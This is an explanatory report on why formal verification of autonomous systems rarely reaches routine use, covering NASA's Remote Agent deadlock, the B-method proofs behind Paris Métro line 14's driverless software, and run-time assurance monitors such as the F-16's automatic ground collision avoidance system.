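# Why rigorous verification programmes for autonomous systems rarely reach deployment

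## Formal verification, autonomous systems and what counts as deployment

Formal verification is the practice of proving mathematically, usually with a computer checking the proof, that a system meets a stated specification under stated assumptions. Researchers have proved properties of compilers, file systems, cryptographic code and the cores of operating systems. Since the 1990s, governments and universities have also paid for proofs about software that controls trains, aircraft, helicopters and cars, where an error can kill someone. Many of those programmes ended with a successful demonstration, but few of their methods became a routine part of building or approving such machines.

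### Specification, model and proof

A specification states precisely what a system must do or must never do, for example that a train's doors are never open while it is moving. A requirement such as "the train should be safe" is too vague to prove.

A model is a mathematical description of the system that includes only what bears on the specification. For the doors, the model only needs to record whether the train is moving and whether the doors are open. The train starts stationary with its doors closed, and four things can happen: the doors can open, but only if the train is stationary; the doors can close; the train can depart, but only if the doors are closed; and the train can stop.

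The proof has two steps. First, the starting state is safe because the train is stopped. Second, each of the four events leads from a safe state to another safe state, because the doors open only at a standstill, the train departs only with its doors closed, and closing the doors or stopping the train can't produce a moving train with open doors. So no sequence of events, however long, ends in the forbidden state. Testing can't show this, because even a million test runs would cover only some of the possible sequences.

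Unlike proof, testing can reveal bugs but can't show that none are left, as Chien (2022) says in *Formal Methods for Trusted Space Autonomy*. Some always seem to remain. Chien, who works at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), cites 0.1 leftover defects per thousand lines of code in the space shuttle's avionics software, which had been checked unusually heavily, and 5 to 55 in a survey of military systems.

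A proof also has gaps, in its assumptions. The door proof assumes that the speed sensor works and that checking the train has stopped and opening the doors are a single indivisible step. If the real software does them one after the other, the train might pull away in between, so the proof does not apply to the real train.

Even a good proof can leave bugs in the parts of a system it omits or takes for granted. CompCert is a compiler (a program that turns source code into machine instructions) with a proof that its output behaves as the source code does. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) report in *The HACMS program* that the researcher John Regehr and colleagues tested a range of C compilers with random programs and found 325 bugs. A few were in CompCert, either in a front end that the proof left out or in the hardware description that it assumed was correct. In the proved part, they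 found no case of wrong code in about six years of processor time.

A proof also doesn't show that the requirements were right. Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether a product is built correctly, from validation, which checks whether it is the right product to build, and a proof settles only verification. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2021) takes this distinction from the software engineer Barry Boehm.

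### From type checkers to proof assistants

Formal methods range from tools that programmers hardly notice to projects that take years, and stronger guarantees generally require more work. Fisher and colleagues show this on a graph of effort against strength of guarantee.

Type checkers are among the formal methods that take the least effort to use. They are built into many programming languages and reject a program that tries, for example, to multiply a name by a date. They scale to as much code as people can write, but they establish only modest properties. Static analysers, which examine code without running it, go a little further. In 2017, Facebook's analyser, Infer, took four hours to check all of the company's phone-app code but less than ten minutes to check a single change, so the company could require every programmer to deal with its findings before a change went in. To run that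 quickly, Infer looked for only two kinds of fault: use of a missing value and failure to give back resources such as memory.

A model checker automatically searches every reachable state of a model for violations of a specification. If it finds one, it prints the steps that lead there, which is a large part of its appeal to engineers. If it searches every state and finds none, the model meets the specification. Whether the program does too depends on how faithfully the model represents it. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019), in *A Summary of Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, call the step from model to code the "last link" and list it among the field's unsolved difficulties. They surveyed papers from 2007 to 2018 and found that model checkers were the most common verification tool for autonomous robots, well ahead of theorem provers. They attribute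 this to the expertise that theorem proving requires.

Proof assistants are among the most labour-intensive verification tools. People (or, lately, AI systems) write the proof, and a small trusted program checks every step. These tools can establish full functional correctness, meaning that the software correctly does everything in its specification. CompCert's 42,000 lines of code and proof took three person-years, and seL4, the operating-system core that later flew on a military helicopter, took about four times as much work. In 2017 the practical limit was around 100,000 lines, and the work required doctoral-level training.

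### State explosion

Model checkers are limited mostly by the number of combinations of states they have to check, which multiplies with every added component. This is called state explosion. A system of ten components, each with ten possible states, has 10^10 (ten billion) combinations. A checker that gets through a million combinations a second would take just under three hours to check them all. With ten more components of the same kind, there are 10^20 combinations, and the same checker would take about three million years.

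Timing makes errors harder to find by testing. When two tasks run side by side and each has ten steps, the computer can interleave those steps in 184,756 different orders. Most are harmless, but an error may need one particular order, which a tester can't easily arrange and may never see. Fisher and colleagues quote engineers at Amazon Web Services who turned to model checking for this reason, after finding the number of reachable states "astronomical". The engineers pointed out that a one-in-a-million event happens every second in a system as large as theirs.

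Engineers have several ways to make the search more manageable. A checker can skip orderings that provably lead to the same result. Better algorithms also help. In one comparison on the same machine, the best 2002 program for solving logical formulas took about 1,000 seconds over a set of 80 problems, and the best 2011 program took 40. But with a plain search, that 25-fold gain is only enough to handle fewer than two extra ten-state components. An engineer can also settle for a partial search, which Chien regards as a more efficient sort of testing, since it finds faults but can't certify that there are none. The most important remedy is abstraction, which means shrinking the model until the search can finish. People have usually done this by hand, which is slow.

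### Remote Agent: an error found, and the same error missed

NASA launched the Deep Space 1 probe in October 1998 to test twelve new technologies in flight. One of them was Remote Agent, AI software from NASA's Ames Research Center and JPL that could run a spacecraft with little help from the ground. Controllers ordinarily send a spacecraft long lists of timed commands, but Remote Agent could work from goals. Bernard, Gamble and colleagues, in *Remote Agent Experiment DS1 Technology Validation Report*, give the example of an instruction to photograph certain asteroids over the coming week while thrusting 90% of the time. A planner turned such goals into a schedule, and a program named the Executive carried it out, managing many tasks at once. A third program, Livingstone, diagnosed faults and proposed repairs.

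*Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes how a group at Ames used the model checker Spin to examine part of the Executive in April and May 1997, while the software was still in development. The Executive was written in Lisp, which Spin couldn't read, so the group condensed about 3,000 lines of Lisp into a 500-line model in Spin's own language. This took roughly twelve person-weeks. Each search covered between 3,000 and 200,000 states and took no more than about 20 seconds.

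The part they modelled prevents tasks from interfering with each other. One task may need the camera on while another needs it off, so each task must first lock the condition it needs in a shared table. Conditions can also fail unexpectedly, for instance when a device switches itself off. A watchdog program, which the engineers called the daemon, sleeps until something changes, then compares the lock table with a database of actual conditions on board, repairs what it can and goes back to sleep.

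The group checked two properties. The first was that a task gives up all its locks before it ends. The second was that if a locked condition breaks, every task relying on it gets stopped. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about time, the second reads:

□(property broken → ◇ tasks informed)

The box means "at every moment" and the diamond means "then or at some later moment". To check a formula, Spin builds a small automaton that recognises exactly the behaviours that would violate it, runs the automaton in step with the model, and searches for a behaviour that fits both. The formula holds for the model if there is no such behaviour.

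Neither property held. Spin's output led the group to five errors. One broke the first property, three broke the second, and the fifth was a harmless inefficiency. The other four came from tasks interleaving in ways nobody had foreseen. In one of them, the daemon could interrupt a task just before it released a lock, and the lock was then never released. The programmers had protected all the surrounding code against interruption, but not the release itself.

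Another of the five concerned how the daemon went to sleep. It first checked a counter to see whether anything had changed while it was busy, and went to sleep if the counter was the same as before. But if a change arrived between the check and the sleep, the daemon would go to sleep without detecting it. As in the train door example, the check and the action should have been a single step. The group proposed a critical section, a stretch of code during which the computer cannot switch to another task.

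Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 on the morning of 17 May 1999. Around seven the next morning controllers noticed that it had not ordered the ion engine to stop thrusting when it should have. The Executive was stuck, though the spacecraft was otherwise healthy. Two tasks inside the Executive had locked up. Call them A and B. Task A waits for a signal from B, does its work and then signals B. Task B acts only when A's signal comes. To avoid sleeping through a signal, A keeps a count of those that it has already handled. The failure then runs like this:

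1. A compares its own count with the running total of B's signals. They match, so there is nothing new, and A's next step is to go to sleep.
2. Before A takes that step, the computer switches to B. B sends its signal, which raises the total and wakes any task that is asleep waiting for it. A is still awake, so the signal wakes nobody.
3. B now waits for A's answer.
4. The computer switches back to A, which carries on from where it left off. It has already done the comparison, so it goes to sleep.
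5. A will send nothing until B's signal wakes it, and B will send nothing until it hears from A. Both wait forever.

This is a deadlock caused by a missing critical section, the same kind of error that Spin had exposed in the daemon two years earlier, but in a different part of the Executive. Havelund and colleagues say nobody had checked that part because the 1997 exercise was meant to try out the technology, without the mandate or staff to cover the whole program, and because the faulty code was written after the exercise ended.

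Testing had also missed it. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues (1999) report in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* that the two tasks had run this race thousands of times on the ground without locking up. The team had tested heavily, but mostly on cheap simulators. Bernard and colleagues count more than 300 tests on those, repeated for six software releases, compared with ten on a bench with flight computers and two on the most realistic testbed.

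The team found the cause by that afternoon and wrote a patch. The mission's managers refused to upload it because it had not been tested enough, and instead accepted a new six-hour scenario using the old code. The scenario ran that Friday and completed the remaining 30% of the experiment's objectives. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* describes how the software responded to the last simulated failure, a thruster stuck off, by switching to another set of thrusters.

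The Ames group spent the following weekend testing whether model checking could have caught the deadlock beforehand, without being told where the fault was. Some members read the source code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. Others, given no hint of what to look for, had a model by Sunday morning, and the checker reported the deadlock. The result is striking, but it was not an entirely fair trial, because the group knew that the failure involved a handshake between two processes, and people on both sides recognised the pattern from 1997. People also did much of the narrowing down by eye.

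The model also relied on a simplified signal counter. The real counter can grow without limit, which would make the number of states infinite, so the group had it count 0, 1, 2 and start over. After exactly three signals, the simplified counter returns to its earlier value, as if no signal had arrived. Nobody had proved that this simplification preserved the program's errors, although the group later built a tool that generated a sound version automatically.

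Ron Garret, who designed the Executive's programming language, tells the story differently in *LISP in Space*, an interview on the CoRecursive podcast. He recalls a formal proof that programs written purely in that language could not deadlock. In his account, a colleague who couldn't get something done within the language called a lower-level Lisp function, so the proof no longer applied. Garret admits his memory is hazy, and some of his account doesn't match the written record. He remembers freeing the stuck software and carrying on, but according to the team's own paper, they stopped the run. The NASA papers also describe no proof as broad as the one he recalls. Still, his explanation is plausible, and it describes the same sort of failure as CompCert's, which arose from an assumption.

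Errors of this kind still occur. In *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*, Younas (2025) set out to recreate a simplified version of the fault behind a large Amazon cloud outage in 2025. The Sensing & Reasoning Lab at Rutgers University now runs a model checker on the protocols that teams of AI agents use to share locks and pass messages, and repairs each protocol until the checker finds no more violations.

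### What autonomy adds

Remote Agent was a fairly favourable case for verification because it reasoned from explicit, hand-written models of the spacecraft, a team monitored it around the clock, and a single command could shut it off. Many autonomous systems have fewer of these advantages.

Autonomy is usually distinguished from automation. A robot on an assembly line may work alone, but its surroundings are controlled so tightly that engineers can predict everything it will do. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) describes an autonomous system as one that makes its own decisions, with little human intervention, in an environment that nobody can fully predict.

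The open environment makes verification difficult because a proof about a machine's effects needs a model of the world as well as of the machine, and designers cannot model conditions they have not thought of. Luckcuck calls the difference between the designers' model and the real surroundings the "reality gap". Even Deep Space 1, which operated in nearly empty space, had one. Its planner's tests assumed that turning the spacecraft took at most 20 minutes, but real turns could take over an hour. Crude models can still be useful. Luckcuck cites a study of one robot in which a low-fidelity simulation reproduced 32 of 33 bugs from field tests, though these bugs were already known, so the study did not test whether simulation would find new ones.

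Learned components, usually neural networks, get their behaviour from training rather than written rules, so engineers can find little in them to read and reason about. They are also hard to specify. The requirement "If you see a pedestrian, stop at least ten feet away" involves perception, decision and braking, and specifying the perception part would mean defining a pedestrian in terms of camera pixels. Researchers therefore tend to prove narrower properties of networks, such as that two images which look identical to a person get the same label. If the system keeps learning in service, the proof covers only an earlier version.

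Another difficulty is the lack of a human operator. Designers of ordinary machines can trust an operator to respond reasonably to unusual situations, but the specification for an autonomous system has to define what is reasonable. Leahy and colleagues observe that a monitor can detect that a car's brakes have weakened, but can't by itself determine whether the car should brake earlier, stop altogether or drive only on easier roads.

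Testing has problems too. To confirm by experience that a vehicle has less than one accident per million hours, its makers would have to operate it on the road, unverified, for a very long time.

### Five steps from the laboratory to routine use

People who report that a verification project "succeeded" can mean very different things. American defence officials speak of transition when a research result moves into a military service, an acquisition programme or a commercial product, and that word alone covers a wide range. A scale of five steps keeps the outcomes apart:

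1. Laboratory result. Researchers have proved or checked something about a model, a piece of code or a simulated system.
2. Demonstration on a real platform. The verified software, or software built with the method, has run on an actual vehicle or spacecraft, under the eyes of its developers and for a limited trial.
3. Pilot project. An organisation that would be a real user tries it on its own system or in its own work, without a commitment to keep it.
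4. Certified product or programme of record. An authority has formally accepted it for use, or it belongs to a defence acquisition programme with its own approved budget line.
5. Routine use. Operators or engineers rely on it in everyday work, with no research project holding it up.

Only the fifth step is deployment, and the steps need not come in order. Facebook routinely used Infer, which no outside authority had to certify. A certified product can also fail to find buyers.

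A vehicle and the method used to verify it can also reach different steps, as they have in space autonomy. Remote Agent reached the second step, but the Spin work of 1997 stayed on the first, since NASA treated it as a feasibility study and qualified the software for flight by conventional testing. A later system, the Autonomous Sciencecraft, reached the fifth step. It began as a six-month demonstration on the Earth Observing One satellite, did well enough to become the mission's main operations software, and ran from 2004 to 2017. Its developers relied mainly on testing and on a safety review of more than 80 ways in which bad commands could harm the satellite. Chien reports that they used few formal methods beyond static code checkers and some automatically generated checks. Most of the missions in Chien's survey put autonomy into routine use without the stronger kinds of proof. One of the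 few exceptions was the Mars Science Laboratory rover, where NASA used Spin again on critical code.

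## The driverless Paris metro line whose software was proved correct

Line 14 of the Paris Métro opened on 15 October 1998 with driverless trains, kept apart by software backed by a mathematical proof. The trains and the verification method reached routine use together, whereas most autonomous spacecraft went into service without strong proofs. Behm, Benoit and colleagues (1999), in *Météor*, named after the project's working title, presented the project as a successful large-scale use of a formal method called B. Pelhate (2001), in *B*, lists seven stations, 7.2 kilometres of track and 19 trains, which could run 85 seconds apart and carry 25,000 passengers an hour in each direction.

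### Errors that testing had missed

RATP, the public company that runs the Paris metro, turned to formal proof after problems with its first safety-critical software, SACEM, a speed-protection system for the suburban RER line A. In the late 1980s SACEM finished its validation tests but then behaved unsafely in track trials. *25 Years of Formal Methods at RATP* (Bonvoisin, 2016) describes how a few software experts, working without tools, used proof to find safety bugs that the tests had missed. Jean-Raymond Abrial, who invented the B method, was one of them. Pelhate, who headed RATP's safety-software workshop, counts about twenty errors in design and code, and says the system entered service a year late.

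RATP still benefited overall. *A History of Formal Methods in Railways* (ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues, 2026) reports that SACEM spared Paris from building another railway line, saving an estimated hundreds of millions of dollars. In 1993 RATP began paying for Atelier B, an industrial toolkit for the B method, and in 1995 it required Météor's supplier, Matra Transport International, to use the method.

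### How B turns a rule into a program

NASA's group had condensed existing Remote Agent code into a model. With B, engineers work in the opposite direction, starting with a model of what the software must do and adding detail in steps until the model is a program. Each step creates proof obligations, which are formulas that someone has to prove before the step counts as correct.

Suppose a line consists of sections, each train fits inside one section, and two trains must never occupy the same one. The engineer first writes an abstract specification. Its data is a function, pos, that gives the section where each train is. Its invariant, the property that must always hold, is:

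for all trains t and u: t ≠ u ⇒ pos(t) ≠ pos(u)

The specification has one operation, a request to move train t from section a to section b. If b is empty, the train may move there. The software may also refuse, in which case nothing changes. The specification doesn't define how the software finds out whether b is empty.

Atelier B now generates the first obligation, that if the invariant holds before the operation, it must hold afterwards. A refusal changes nothing, so that case is trivial. If t moves to b, all the other trains stay where they were, and none is in b because b was empty, so the invariant still holds.

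Next comes refinement. The trackside computer in this example has no list of trains. It only stores a flag for each section, occ(s), which is either true or false. The engineer writes down how the flags relate to the trains:

occ(s) = true ⇔ some train t has pos(t) = s

The refined operation reads the flag for b. If the flag is false, the program sets occ(b) to true and occ(a) to false, and lets the train go. Otherwise it holds the train.

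This refinement requires a further proof that whatever the program does matches something the specification allows, and that the flags still agree with the trains afterwards. The program grants a request only when occ(b) is false, so b is empty and the specification allows the move. Afterwards b's flag is true, which is correct because t is now in b. The flag for a is false, which is correct only if a held no other train. The invariant already guarantees this, so the proof about the program relies on the proof about the specification.

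If the programmer forgot to clear the flag for a, nobody could prove this obligation, because the computer would record a train in an empty section. That bug would block the section permanently, but it wouldn't cause a collision.

A real project may need several refinements, and engineers stop refining when the model contains only instructions that an ordinary programming language also has. A translator then turns the model into code, which for Météor was written in Ada.

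Atelier B tries to prove the obligations automatically, and people deal with those it can't prove. Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues at CLEARSY, the company behind Atelier B, explain in *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (2020) that an unproved obligation may be true but too hard for the prover, may need a mathematical rule the prover lacks, or may be false because the engineer made a mistake. Engineers look for mistakes first. They can also add rules, but a wrong rule could let a false obligation through, so each rule must be proved. If a second prover can't do this, the engineer writes the proof in words and an outsider checks it.

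### What Matra proved, and what happened afterwards

Météor's safety-critical software consisted of 1,150 B components totalling about 115,000 lines, which became 86,000 lines of Ada. The components produced 27,800 proof obligations. According to ter Beek and colleagues, the tools discharged more than 90% of these automatically and people proved 8.1%, or about 2,250, by hand. Leuschel's *New Ways of Using Formal Models in Industry* (2021) puts the automatic share at 83%. Lecomte and colleagues give the same figure for a typical later train-protection project, so someone may have mixed up the two projects.

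Proof replaced unit testing, in which programmers run each small piece of a program on sample inputs. Accounts differ on whether it also replaced integration testing, which checks that the pieces work together. Ter Beek and colleagues write that the engineers kept integration testing, while Lecomte and colleagues write that it almost disappears with B. Pelhate's diagram of the process probably explains the difference, since it includes integration tests only between B code and other code. The engineers still tested the complete system.

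Lecomte and colleagues report that no bugs turned up after the proof was complete, either in testing or in passenger service. RATP never had to modify the software, which was still at version 1.0 in 2021. RATP retired it in 2024, when it extended the line and replaced the automatic control system (RATP, *Vous faciliter la ville avec le métro automatique*, 2026).

This record is impressive, but the reports of it come from the customer and from people who develop or sell B tools, and a small software fault is easier to hide than a collision. The record also can't show how much the proof contributed to safety, because other railway suppliers have built safe products with other methods.

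There is less evidence on cost. Pelhate says software written in B cost about as much as conventional software, for higher quality. After a later project in New York, Essamé and Dollé judged B cheaper once validation was included, in *B in Large-Scale Projects* (2006), quoted by Leuschel. But ter Beek and colleagues know of only one cost-benefit analysis of formal methods in railways, and it concerned a different kind of system.

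### Why it went through

The customer, RATP, probably mattered most. It had seen testing fail, paid for the tools and made its supplier use them. Lecomte and colleagues conclude from 25 years of experience that industry takes up formal methods only if a standard or a customer requires them, or if they make some process about ten times faster. Météor is one of their examples of a customer requiring them.

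The problem also suited proof. Trains move in one dimension along a track, and on line 14 platform doors kept passengers off it. If something is wrong, the software can apply the emergency brake, and a stopped metro train is usually safe, whereas a car that stops on an open road may not be. Trains must not collide, run too fast or cross a switch that isn't locked, and these few rules hardly change over the decades. The calculations are also fairly simple, mostly true-or-false equations about the track and whole-number arithmetic for braking.

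Matra also kept the program simple enough to prove. Pelhate says that B applied only to sequential code that nothing can interrupt. A typical train-protection program runs a single top-level function once per cycle, so it contains no interleaved tasks like those that deadlocked Remote Agent.

EN 50128, a railway standard that recommends formal methods, helped B later. It can't explain Météor's use of B, because its first edition appeared in 2001, nearly three years after the line opened.

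### The standard and the later lines

EN 50128 sorts software into safety integrity levels according to how rarely it may fail dangerously. At the two highest levels, the accepted probability of a dangerous failure is between 10^-7 and 10^-9 per hour, and the standard highly recommends formal methods. Suppliers could still comply by testing alone, according to Bonvoisin, although Ter Beek and colleagues sometimes call formal methods mandatory. European procurement rules also stopped RATP from requiring the B method. Its tenders had to accept any method with equivalent proving power, and some suppliers offered design tools that involved no proof.

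RATP responded by buying proof tools that work on finished software and giving them to suppliers. From 2010 its own engineers used a similar approach, called PERF, to check the control software for lines 5 and 13. Bonvoisin reports that they found unsafe bugs every time they used PERF, that the validation phase had missed all of them, and that RATP could fix them before the trains ran. This is better evidence for the value of proof than Météor's clean record, because the same software went through both kinds of checking. But Bonvoisin was describing his own company's method, and he doesn't say how many bugs there were.

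EN 50716, the 2023 successor to EN 50128, extends the strong recommendation of formal proof to all four integrity levels. Aviation's software standard, DO-178C, also accepts formal methods.

B spread to other lines. Siemens, which took over Matra's transport business, used it for the driverless shuttle at Roissy airport. The shuttle's model had 183,000 lines and 43,610 proof obligations, of which people had to prove only 3.3%, or about 1,440, by hand. That was roughly a third fewer manual proofs than Météor needed, though the shuttle's model was more than 50% larger. Siemens then used B on New York's Canarsie line, where trains with and without the new equipment shared the track, and on Paris line 1, according to CLEARSY's *Analysis of the safety critical software of the PARIS CBTC line 1*. RATP finished automating line 1 in 2012.

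Alstom built B into a standard product, Urbalis 400, which by 2020 equipped more than 100 metros and held about a quarter of the world market for radio-based train control. Railways also use model checking for interlockings, the systems that stop two trains from getting conflicting routes. SNCF, the French national railway, began such a project in 2023, and it was still running in 2026.

Even in railways, formal methods have advanced unevenly. Ter Beek and colleagues recall from their own dealings with industry that when large manufacturers absorbed smaller ones, they often standardised development and dropped formal methods. They also suspect that some projects failed and that nobody published the results.

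Outside railways, B has had much less success. Lecomte and colleagues describe a project with the chip maker STMicroelectronics that produced circuit designs from proved specifications. The circuits passed their tests, but the method found no market. One model took 190 iterations and five major restructurings, and the work occupied CLEARSY's best people. People in other industries told CLEARSY that firms don't hire PhDs, or that proof may work for trains, which move in one dimension, but planes fly in three.

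### What remained unproved

Météor's proof covered its safety-critical software but not timing or the basic software underneath. It also depended on the hardware and on Atelier B, which its developers had not formally verified. Such projects also leave some of their application code unproved. The typical later project that Lecomte and colleagues describe has about 100,000 lines of B and another 110,000 lines of handwritten code for functions that don't affect safety.

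Safety proofs also don't guarantee a useful service. In the toy example, a program that refused every request would satisfy the specification, but no train would move.

The requirements are another weak point, since a proof does not establish that they are right. Abrial (2007), in *Formal Methods*, complains that industrial requirements documents are usually almost nonexistent or far too wordy, and that engineers generally have to rewrite them before starting a serious model.

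Correct software can also fail if its data is wrong. Train-control programs rely on tables of speed limits, slopes and signal positions that differ for each line. In December 2019 a French high-speed train crossed a switch at 165 km/h where the limit was 100, because its control system was displaying a maximum of 170. Investigators traced this to an error in the system's data that verification had missed. Engineers used to spend more than six months checking such tables by hand, comparing perhaps 100,000 items against 1,000 rules. They now write the rules in B, and a tool checks the data in minutes. When Siemens first tried one of these tools on data with three deliberate errors, it found those three and a fourth that had not been planted.

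The hardest step is going from a proof about the software to a proof about the whole railway. Alstom had proved that its Urbalis trackside software matched its specification, but this didn't show that the algorithm kept real trains apart, because the software uses calculated positions, which may differ from the trains' true positions. In 2018 Alstom, CLEARSY and the University of Düsseldorf used Event-B, an extension of B for whole systems, to relate the calculated positions to the true ones. CLEARSY had already spent two years on a similar analysis of New York's Flushing line. It proved that trains could not collide, derail or exceed their speed limits as long as each subsystem behaved as assumed. Much of the benefit came from finding those assumptions and writing them down. Bonvoisin wrote in 2016 that RATP had almost mastered safety-critical software but was still far from mastering the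 whole system.

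## Ground collision avoidance on the F-16 and the use of run-time monitors

RATP's engineers could prove so much about line 14 partly because a metro train can respond to danger by applying its emergency brake. Run-time assurance provides a similar fallback for machines whose main controller is too complicated to verify. While the machine runs, a simple trusted monitor checks what the controller is doing and switches to a safe backup when necessary. The best-known example is an automatic system on American F-16 fighters, in service since 2014, that pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. It is in routine use, though its developers seem to have relied far more on testing than on proof.

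### How a monitor can replace a proof about the controller

The classic design is Simplex. The computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues described it in *The Simplex Architecture for Safe Online Control System Upgrades*, and as the title suggests, they wanted engineers to be able to replace control software on a running system without endangering it. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe four parts:

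- The primary controller does the real work. It can be a neural network, a large program or a human pilot, and nobody has to verify it fully.
- The monitor checks the machine's state and the controller's commands for signs that the machine is about to break a safety rule.
- The backup controller always has a safe command ready, such as full braking.
- The switching logic decides which controller's command reaches the machine.

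A proof about the last three parts holds whatever the primary controller does, so engineers can retrain a neural network without repeating the proof. Verifying a neural-network flight controller by traditional means would take hundreds of billions of hours of testing, according to *Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023).

The monitor has to act before the machine breaks the rule. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything yet, but no backup can save it. Engineers therefore look for a smaller set of states from which the backup can always keep the machine safe, and the monitor keeps the machine inside that set. This requires an accurate model of how the machine moves, sensors that measure its state correctly, and a backup that can keep the machine safe starting from any state in the set. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop and stay stopped as a car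 can, so its backup may have to end in a circle at a safe height.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) describes a variant in which the backup can be an untrusted program, because the monitor simulates each escape path the backup proposes and accepts only safe ones. If a new proposal fails the check, the machine follows the last path that passed.

ASTM International's standard F3269 covers run-time assurance on uncrewed aircraft. It follows Simplex in putting most of the burden of verification on the monitor, switch and backup, which gives manufacturers a possible route to certifying controllers that can't meet existing standards by themselves. It also allows several backups, such as one that avoids the ground and another that avoids no-fly zones. Hobbs and colleagues call the best way to combine them an open research question. An aircraft that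 always deals with the most urgent danger first might avoid the ground by flying into forbidden airspace.

### A vehicle approaching an obstacle

Suppose a vehicle is moving at 5 m/s towards a stationary obstacle and can brake at 2 m/s². Its stopping distance is its speed squared divided by twice its braking rate, or 6.25 m. The monitor checks the distance every 0.1 seconds, and the vehicle travels 0.5 m between checks. The monitor must therefore hand over to the brakes if a check finds the obstacle within

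5 × 0.1 + 5² / (2 × 2) = 0.5 + 6.25 = 6.75 m

If the obstacle is 6.76 m away, the controller can keep control for another 0.1 seconds. At the next check the obstacle is 6.26 m away, which is still just enough.

The proof uses the margin m, the room that would be left in front of the vehicle if it braked to a halt now:

m = d − v² / 2a

Here d is the distance to the obstacle, v the speed and a the braking rate. During full braking, d and the stopping distance both shrink by v metres per second, so m stays constant. The monitor leaves the controller in charge only if m will still be at least zero at the next check. Otherwise it brakes, and m doesn't change. So m never becomes negative, and the vehicle never hits the obstacle. This is the same kind of argument as the one about the train doors, and it doesn't depend on what the controller is designed to do.

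It depends on exact sensors, brakes that work instantly and a controller that holds its speed between checks. An untrusted controller can't be assumed to hold its speed. If it accelerated at 2 m/s² until the next check, the vehicle would reach 5.2 m/s and the handover distance would have to be 7.27 m. A 0.2-second delay in the brakes would add at least another metre.

Weaker brakes make a bigger difference. The table shows what happens if the road is slippery but the monitor still uses 6.75 m.

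| Actual braking | Handover distance needed | Worst impact speed with handover at 6.75 m |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s² | 6.75 m | no impact |
| 1.5 m/s² | 8.83 m | 2.5 m/s |
| 1 m/s² | 13 m | 3.5 m/s |

The monitor's program would still meet its specification in all three cases, but the proof would assume better brakes than the vehicle has. An engineer could assume the worst case and set the monitor to always hand over at 13 m, but on a dry road it would then interrupt the controller more than six metres too early.

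Switching abruptly to full braking is also rough on passengers and machinery. A newer technique, active set invariance filtering, changes the controller's command only as much as safety requires. For example, the filter might allow the margin to shrink by no more than its own current size per second. The controller's acceleration u must then satisfy

u ≤ a(m / v − 1)

At 5 m/s, the vehicle may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² when its margin is 10 m. When the margin is 5 m, it may hold its speed but not accelerate. At 2.5 m it must brake at 1 m/s² or harder, and at zero it must brake fully. Hobbs and colleagues say the second version of F3269 opens the way for such filters.

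Either kind of monitor protects only against the dangers its designers specified. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that most monitors deal with immediate dangers such as collisions, not with whether the vehicle can still complete its route.

### Auto GCAS: first, do not get in the pilot's way

On the F-16, the untrusted controller is the pilot, who may pass out in a hard turn or lose track of which way is up. Lockheed Martin developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) with the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it started a recovery. If that path meets the terrain on a stored map, plus a safety buffer, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is on course to clear the ground.

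The developers required Auto GCAS first to do no harm, then not to interfere, and only then to prevent collisions. It must not act during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly, or when a component it depends on has failed. A broken navigation unit, for instance, might otherwise make the system roll the aircraft upside down and pull into the ground. The pilot can interrupt a recovery or turn the whole system off.

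Hobbs, of the Air Force Research Laboratory, and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the developers decided that a recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it could still work. This limited how much margin they could add to allow for an uncertain model.

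The US Air Force began using Auto GCAS in autumn 2014, 19 years after that study. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. Auto GCAS pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Tal Galaor, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli subsidiary, said in December 2026 that the system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). This is the manufacturer's count, given while announcing a sale to Israel. Counting a save also means guessing what the pilot would otherwise have done, though there is little doubt when the pilot was unconscious in a steep dive.

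The US Navy plans to install the system on its Super Hornet and Growler jets, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*. After one of its F-16s crashed into the sea in January 2026, Taiwan's government wrote to the US Air Force's chief of staff asking for faster work on the system. The new flight software was still in testing in October, according to *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026) in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報.

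### More flight testing than proof

Hobbs and colleagues describe pilot studies for the F-16's ground collision avoidance system, test pilots' experience, a manoeuvre that engineers verified in advance, and built-in checks for failed hardware and software. The engineering paper they cite most often on the system, by Swihart and colleagues, covers its "design, integration, & flight test". Hobbs and colleagues mention no formal proof of the fielded system, although they recommend formal methods for checking monitors in general and cite many research projects that have used them this way.

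A proof would also have been harder than for the braking vehicle. Auto GCAS simulates its recovery path in flight, and a program can check that path only at a limited number of points. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't strictly prove the path safe between those points, but consider it good enough for most practical purposes. The simple theorem that the aircraft never hits the ground would be false, because the developers deliberately left cases in which the system must not act. A true theorem would need a long list of exceptions, along with assumptions about the terrain map and the sensors.

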